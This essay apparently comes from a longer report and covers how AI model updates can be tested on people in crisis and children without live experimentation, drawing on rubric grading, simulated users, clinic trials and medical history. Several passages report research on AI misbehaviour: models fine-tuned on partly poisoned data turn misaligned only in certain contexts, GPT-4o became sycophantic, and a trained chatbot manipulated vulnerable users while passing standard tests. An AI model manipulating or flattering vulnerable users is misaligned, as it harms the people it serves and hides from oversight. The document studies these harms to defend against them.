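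Detecting rare harms requires large tests. If an update gravely harms one person in 1,000, a developer must test about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once. A system that releases a new version every five hours would need about 100,000 test conversations a week. Testing many candidate updates also makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by chance. If each harmful candidate has a 10% chance of passing and the developer tries ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

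Tests on excluded topics can also miss harm that appears only in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

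Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o seemed almost perfectly aligned on standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a format that resembled code. Further training on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples did not remove the problem. They call their set-up small-scale and artificial, but mixtures of mostly good and some bad data are common in real training.

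The most dangerous conversations for a gated assistant may be those that combine an excluded subject with an eligible one, as when a suicidal child asks for help with fractions. A model that had learned a bad habit from homework feedback could fail that child even if it did well on separate tests of crisis messages and homework questions. The tests therefore need to include crises that appear in the middle of recipes, code and school exercises.

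Manipulation of vulnerable users can be hard to detect. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to its training improved its scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers concluded that developers should inspect conversations like those used in training. An eligibility rule makes this difficult for excluded users, because the developer has no conversations in which they received the new responses.

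A developer can combine the designs by gating every update and giving excluded users a version that has already served everyone else for a few weeks. Sycophancy in GPT-4o became obvious within days, so even a short delay would have protected excluded users from it. The delay would not reveal harms that affect only these users, and they would get improvements later. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, particularly when updates are frequent and mostly concern tone.

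### What a developer can promise

An eligibility rule lets a developer promise not to deliberately try unproven responses on anyone the rule recognises as excluded, but not that trials on other people won't affect those who are excluded. To promise that, the developer would need a frozen model, and the promise would hold only until that model was replaced with a version that had learned from the trials.

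When children share a model with other users, experiments on those users can change what the assistant tells children. A parent who reads "we don't experiment on children" may conclude otherwise, so the developer should disclose this and explain how it tests each update on conversations with children before release.

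## Can simulations, expert grading and consented trials replace the missing feedback?

A developer can learn something about how a new response would work without showing it to people in crisis. Clinicians can grade answers that no user receives, a language model can simulate a patient, and volunteers can consent to a trial. Each method avoids some of the faults of live ratings but misses part of what happens when a worried person asks an assistant for help.

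### Grading against a rubric

In the blood-clot example, users preferred the answer that told them they had strained a muscle. A doctor comparing the two answers would probably not make that mistake. Developers can collect such judgments at scale by having doctors write down in advance what a good answer contains, as in OpenAI's HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

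Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria written by physicians. A criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something the answer should not do. A language model reads the answer and marks which criteria it meets. The score is

score = (points of all criteria met) / (all positive points available).

For the sore calf, a rubric might give 8 points for advising an examination the same day, 5 for naming breathlessness as a reason to call an ambulance, 2 for plain language, and −9 for blaming a muscle without mentioning a clot. If both answers are plainly worded, the advice to see a doctor scores 8 + 2 = 10 of 15 points, or 0.67. The reassuring answer scores 2 − 9 = −7, or −0.47, so the rubric reverses the users' ranking.

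A model with a good average score can still give some bad answers. The survey reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that worst-case performance was about a third lower, with emergencies among the weak points. HealthBench measures the worst case by drawing several answers to the same question and keeping the lowest score. The worst case matters because a user with chest pain usually gets only one answer. Newer models probably score higher than those in the survey.

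### OpenAI's changes to crisis responses

OpenAI has used expert grading on the kinds of conversation that an eligibility rule would exclude. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. According to OpenAI, these clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated answers from different models, and advised on the approach. The company turned their work into detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, trained the model further, and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

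| Kind of conversation | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI doesn't attribute these gains to live exploration. If they are real, a developer can greatly change how an assistant answers people in crisis without first randomly assigning them different responses.

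However, the size of the gains is uncertain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the automated grading and OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. This selection favours any new model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail one conversation in ten at random. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better.

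The clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 responses are a partial check. They also favour the new model, but they compare it with GPT-4o instead of the August version, so they can't confirm a rise from 27% to 92%. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations, ran the tests and published the results. It also estimated that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real traffic, but this estimate too measures agreement with its own guides. A response can follow those guides fully and still lead someone to close the app without telling anyone.

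### Members of the public with scripted illnesses

Grading an answer can't show whether people understand it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study, led from Oxford, that tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Everyone then said what the condition might be and where to seek help.

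Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that, given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%. Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the control group did better on conditions, at 47%, and about as well on actions.

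While talking to participants, the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone. Participants often left out important details. In one case, Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant hadn't mentioned where the pain was. Participants then failed to adopt many of the correct suggestions, which accounts for the remaining fall to the participants' 34.5%. A doctor grading the transcripts would have noticed when a model missed the condition, but not when a participant failed to adopt a correct suggestion, because the transcript contained the correct answer.

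Standard tests predicted these results poorly. Heise reports that in 26 of 30 comparisons, the models' scores on medical exam questions were higher than the results of people using the models. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users' results were below 20%.

The study may overstate the gap because of its limits. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that people experienced with language models probably wrote the queries used to test the models "alone". The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail, or in less. The models were also older and lacked extended reasoning. However, a GP on the research team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

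Developers can use this kind of study to replace some live exploration, since participants with invented symptoms can compare a new response with the baseline without anyone's health depending on the answer. A trial with one scenario per person would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 34.5% to 40%. That is feasible for a major release but not for an assistant that changes every few hours.

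### Simulated users

A simulated user costs far less than a volunteer and can talk to every new version. The Oxford researchers also tried this, using language models as patients. According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the simulated patients got better results than the real participants and didn't accurately reflect how people behaved. A developer relying on them would have overestimated how much the chatbots helped.

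One remedy is to make the simulated patients communicate less clearly. *VeriSim* (2026) did so and found that the scores of three medical models fell by about 16 to 22 points, including a drop from 79.2 to 63.1 for OpenBioLLM-70B. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism.

A simulated patient may converse convincingly and still be unrealistic. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression. The simulated patients answered individual questions differently from the real people, but this was not visible in the distribution of total scores. Two people can both score 12 on the PHQ-9 even if one mainly sleeps badly and the other thinks about death nearly every day. An assistant tested only on typical combinations of symptoms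 might fail the second person.

It isn't clear what a simulation should be compared with. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests mental-health chatbots on simulated conversations, notes that clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly. It also warns that simulated users may reproduce harmful stereotypes, particularly of people who belong to several minority groups.

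*SIM-UT* (2026) is closer to practical use. It describes testing medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India with simulated users, which were based on real conversations and checked by the local teams. The tests led to changes in the chatbots' instructions and in how the software directed requests. The developers need to test these changes again whenever the underlying model changes. According to *SIM-UT*, simulation reduces but does not eliminate the failures that reach real users, so live monitoring remains necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the users and judged the results, and the chatbot tested in India was also a Claude model.

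OpenAI has also begun to evaluate ChatGPT in simulated long conversations about mental health, where its safeguards had been weakest. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the evaluations but gave no results.

Developers could check their simulations against the logs of excluded conversations, which show how real people reacted to the baseline. They could have simulated users talk to the same baseline, then compare how often simulated and real users leave out a symptom, ignore advice or stop writing. A simulator that fails this test is a poor guide to how people would react to a new response, but one that passes may still be wrong, since the logs show only reactions to the baseline.

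### Trials in clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model during real patient visits, with a clinician between the model and the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts but always made the decision themselves.

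Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits. Before that, staff had audited 100 cases from an earlier version and found no harmful effects. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study, and Penda reviewed every report of possible harm as it came in. Patients had signed a general form that allowed research on their data, but the committee did not require separate consent for this study.

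Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

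Patients' behaviour was also a misleading measure of quality. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got medicine, even if they didn't need it.

For the clinicians without access, the tool ran silently. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. An infant in the other group also died after red alerts, early on, when the alerts did not appear reliably. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. But the first death shows a moral problem with silent testing. A developer who silently tests a new crisis detector needs to decide beforehand what to do if it flags someone the current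 one missed.

A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured more closely whether patients recovered. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. This time patients consented to the trial, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible people declined. More than a third of those analysed were under 18. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

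Experts had nonetheless rated the AI group's notes as clearly better, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

A study at two Nigerian clinics helps explain why good grades may not lead to better health. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients, and didn't know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. For example, the feedback led health workers to drop unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary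 tests for urinary infections. Someone who reads only the notes can't know what the health worker overlooked, and a clinician grading chatbot transcripts has the same problem.

The Nigerian design was also unusually safe. A physician examined and treated every patient independently, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. A developer could copy this by inviting patients in a waiting room to ask a new version of an assistant about their symptoms. Their doctor could then judge the advice with full knowledge of the patient and correct any errors within the hour.

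The safety results from these clinics don't carry over to an open chatbot, where no clinician checks the model's advice before the patient acts on it. In the second Kenyan trial, experts judged 4.2% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A trained clinician can ignore such an alert, but a frightened parent at home may follow it. A chatbot could more easily adopt Penda's follow-up calls. Users who agreed could get a message a week later asking whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found, which is the information missing from the log in the blood-clot example.

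### Trials with people who are ill or suicidal

Several trials have let people with mental health problems talk directly to a chatbot. The best known, published in 2025, tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot designed for mental health. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* describes the participants as adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial assigned 210 people either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among those who used it, and their weight concerns were still lower after eight weeks.

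The researchers read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. They had excluded people who were actively suicidal. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot on people who were not in acute crisis. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because almost any regular attention might help more than waiting.

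Other trials have used stronger comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared generative and rule-based versions of the chatbot Woebot in a two-week trial with 160 adults. Neither participants nor researchers knew who had which version. An assistant's developer could compare a new version with the baseline in the same way.

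Supervision is feasible in a small study. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the person. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would produce alerts for about 800. This supervision would still work for a trial of that size, but hardly for a service as large as ChatGPT.

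People at risk of suicide have also taken part in much larger trials of other kinds of support. Simon and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 18,882 American outpatients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts to one of three groups. All of them kept their usual care. One group was also offered extra care management, and another was offered a coached online course in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. The third group was offered nothing extra. Patients could decline either offer, but those in the usual-care group did not give individual consent because the review boards had waived it for the random assignment.

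Over 18 months, 3.9% of those offered the course harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 3.1% of the usual-care group. After allowing for chance, the researchers concluded that the offer had raised the risk. They could not explain why, and most people offered the course never actively took part in it.

This result is evidence both for and against excluding people in crisis. It confirms that a plausible, well-meant response can harm them, which is the reason for excluding them, but only a randomised trial revealed the harm. Expert graders would probably have approved of the course because it was based on a treatment they trusted. A health system that simply offered it to everyone would not have noticed a difference of less than one percentage point.

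### What each source can detect

The sources differ mainly in how far they follow a person after the answer appears.

| Source | Correctness of the answer | Users' understanding | Users' actions | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Yes, as far as experts agree | No | No | Only in the cases that graders read |
| Simulated users | Yes, with a reliable grader | A guess | A guess | Can find dangerous answers but not how often real people get them |
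| Volunteers with scripted illnesses | Yes | Yes | Only what they say they would do | No |
| Consented trials with patients | Yes, if a clinician also examines them | Yes | Yes, with follow-up | Only in very large trials |

None of these methods supplies what the logs lack, the average rating that excluded users would have given a new response. They mostly supply something more useful, since those ratings would often have been misleading. But a rubric score isn't that average rating, so a developer can't use it as the missing reward in the earlier formulas.

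Rare harm is the hardest to detect. Suppose the baseline gravely harms one user in 1,000 and a new response gravely harms two in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group, more than any trial described here, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Expert grading and simulation can remove the dangers that people already know to look for. To find other dangers, a developer has to keep monitoring after launch, for example by having reviewers read a random sample of crisis conversations and by investigating every report of serious harm.

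### Medicine's experience with exclusion

Drug researchers once excluded vulnerable people for the same reasons that AI developers might today. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant, including those who used contraception, out of early drug trials unless the drug was for a life-threatening disease.

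Women took the drugs anyway once they were on sale. In 2001, the US General Accounting Office reported that eight of the ten prescription drugs withdrawn since 1997 had posed greater health risks to women than to men. This may be partly because doctors had prescribed four of the eight mostly to women. In 2013, about 20 years after the sleeping pill zolpidem reached the American market, the FDA halved the recommended starting dose for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams, because women eliminate the drug more slowly and could still be impaired when driving the next morning. Early data had already pointed to the difference, so including women in studies was not enough unless someone also analysed their results separately and acted on them.

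Drug research had a similar gap for children. In the early 1990s, about four in five drug labels in the United States lacked adequate dosing information for children, so doctors often reduced the adult dose by weight. The resulting dose can be too high or too low. In the 1950s, newborns died from the antibiotic chloramphenicol because their bodies couldn't break it down fast enough. Young children turned out to need more of the epilepsy drug gabapentin per kilogram than older children.

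The gap has lasted longer for pregnancy. Adam, Polifka and Friedman (2011) examined 172 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2000 and 2010. The risk of birth defects was still undetermined for 97.7% of them, and 73.3% had no data from human pregnancies. In 2020, the main trials of the first Covid-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women, who then had to decide about vaccination without evidence from those trials.

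Since the 1990s, regulators have moved from excluding these groups to including them with protection. In 1993, the FDA withdrew its 1977 restriction, and Congress required trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women. A 1997 law gave companies six more months of market exclusivity for studying their drugs in children, and a 2003 law let the FDA require such studies. These studies have led to new information about use in children on roughly a thousand drug labels. The revised Common Rule, in force since 2018, no longer lists pregnant women as an example of a vulnerable group. Researchers still often begin with adults, move to children once they know more, and have an independent board that can stop a trial.

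A developer could follow the same order. Clinicians would first grade a new response to people in crisis, and the developer would use simulated users to look for ways it fails. Adults who were once suicidal but are now well could then test how it reads. People with current suicidal thoughts would receive it last, and only if they consented, were already under a clinician's care, and had someone watching the conversation.

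One weakness in the comparison with medicine is that drug trials measure blood levels, symptoms and deaths, whereas an assistant usually records only a thumbs-up. Such limited feedback would not justify including vulnerable people in a trial.

Unlike drugs, assistants change constantly, so a careful trial of one version may be out of date before the results appear. Developers could reduce this problem by testing practices instead of versions. For example, they could test whether it helps to ask someone directly if they have a plan to kill themselves, or to offer to stay in the conversation while they call a friend. If a practice proved helpful, developers could train later models to follow it and use expert grading to check that they do.
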